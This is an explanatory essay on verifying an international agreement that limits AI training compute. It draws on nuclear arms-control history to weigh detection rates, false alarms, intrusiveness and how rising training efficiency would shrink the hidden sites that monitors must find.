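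START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. New START scored 56.84 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Miars and colleagues thought politics explained the exceptions to this pattern better than danger did. For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to systems and training data.

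This index is easier to produce than a rating based on error rates, because most of the information it needs is in the treaties. It is useful for comparing what negotiators have agreed to, but it doesn't measure how well the checks work. The extra checks at Edmunds and Strait's rocket motor plant would probably raise an intensity score, although they would not catch any more violators. An inspection that often produced false alarms could also raise the score.

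The intermediate-range treaty illustrates the difference. It has the third-highest score, yet it collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) partly blames the two governments' failure to make full use of the commission set up to settle such disputes.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal. Daley notes that they also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work.

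Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. In an invented example, seismologists record 50 suspicious events a year, five of which are tests. If inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test, three inspections have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. Negotiators with such figures would have known how much the four extra inspections raised the chance of detection, but they would still have had to decide whether 28% was enough.

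Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is always a political settlement. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable views, and political leaders choose within that range. The same would be true of the AI agreement. A 72% chance of detection might satisfy a government that thinks a secret training run would give its rival a short lead, but it would not satisfy one that thinks whichever country first builds a much more capable model will permanently dominate the other.

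Daley's other main argument is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI would let the other side learn more from the same data, including data it had stored for years. A government that fears this will share less, which makes it harder to tell whether it is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

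Suppose the monitors in the 500-site example lower the screening threshold so that they flag 90% of hidden sites but also 15% of innocent ones. Overall detection rises from 72% to 81%, but foreign inspectors enter 75 innocent sites in each round instead of 25. Some of those sites will hold commercial or military secrets.

A better monitor can also reduce intrusion. If screening still caught 80% of hidden sites but flagged only 1% of innocent ones, inspectors would enter five innocent sites instead of 25. Daley's argument is therefore strongest when monitors improve detection by collecting more data or inspecting more sites, and weaker when they use existing data to better distinguish hidden sites from innocent ones. Even then, the inspected state may worry about what else those data reveal.

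Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley accepts that nobody has shown that this is possible against a determined government. Until someone does, the rating should report how many innocent sites inspectors would enter and what they would learn there.

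### Could the figures do harm?

The invented rating's range of 33 to 95% partly answers the objection that numbers give false precision. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) offers a more formal way to produce such ranges, in which analysts set limits on probabilities they can't state exactly, and uses an arms control inspection as an example. If analysts know only that screening detects 50 to 90% of hidden sites and that inspection confirms 80 to 99% of those, overall detection is between 40 and 89%. But a range calculated this way doesn't cover methods of cheating that nobody thought to include, so the rating should list the methods it covers.

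A more serious danger is that a score for each evasion path would show a violator which one to choose, and in an agreement between two countries, the other party is the potential violator. Daley suggests giving sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. The parties could also measure false-alarm rates together, since both want to avoid false accusations and the results help a violator much less. To measure detection, each could run its own red-team exercises and publish only an overall range.

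This would limit what outsiders could check. A legislator would have to trust that the government had tried hard to defeat its own monitoring, and a government that wanted the agreement approved would have a reason not to try hard.

Opponents of an agreement could also quote a 72% detection probability as a 28% chance of being cheated. Daley describes a similar dispute over a nuclear test ban. Muffling a test in a cavity was a real possibility, but opponents of the ban assumed it would be easy and called any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not determine either side's standard for acceptable risk.

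Opponents can do this without a rating, and may find it easier when nobody has stated any assumptions. A rating should also include the result without an agreement. American analysts could still screen Chinese sites from space, but would have no right to inspect them. Even if screening worked as well as before, the hidden site would be one of about 26 suspicious buildings, and the analysts would have little chance of identifying it.

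The two governments could agree on a standard before seeing any results, which would make it harder to change the standard later to fit the results. If they required at least 60% detection and no more than one false accusation a year, the invented rating would pass on its central estimates but fail at the pessimistic end of both ranges. They would then need to run more trials or decide to accept the risk.

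### How quickly would a rating go out of date?

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. One estimate that Parshall uses is that efficiency has recently tripled each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation. That run would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so the parties would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵ to keep the agreement useful.

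They would then be looking for a much smaller site, since about 1,100 H100 chips could finish the new run in the same 146 days, using roughly one megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as training requires less computing power, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites hold up better.

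There would also be many more candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres of about one megawatt or more between 1,325 and 30,000. Suppose the figure is 10,000, and screening now catches 20% of hidden sites while still flagging 5% of innocent ones. The detection probability falls from 72% to 18%. Each round leads to 500 inspections of innocent sites and five false accusations, up from 25 inspections and 0.25 accusations two years earlier.

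A violator could instead keep all 10,000 chips and finish the smaller run in 16 days. With one round of checks every 146 days, most such runs would be over before inspectors arrived.

Fast progress also shortens the time in which finding a secret run is useful. Parshall's two-year target assumes an agreement that slows progress in hardware and training methods. At today's pace, that period is about four and a half months, because a longer run would be overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods. If the evader kept the same number of sites, inspections with a 95% chance of success over two years would have just over a 40% chance in four and a half months.

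More trials of the old violation would not fix any of this. The parties would have to redo the rating with a smaller violation and a shorter deadline, probably at least once a year. They would also need to check that training computation was still worth monitoring. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computation when it answers questions. Monitors could then catch every undeclared run above the limit and still miss a large advance.
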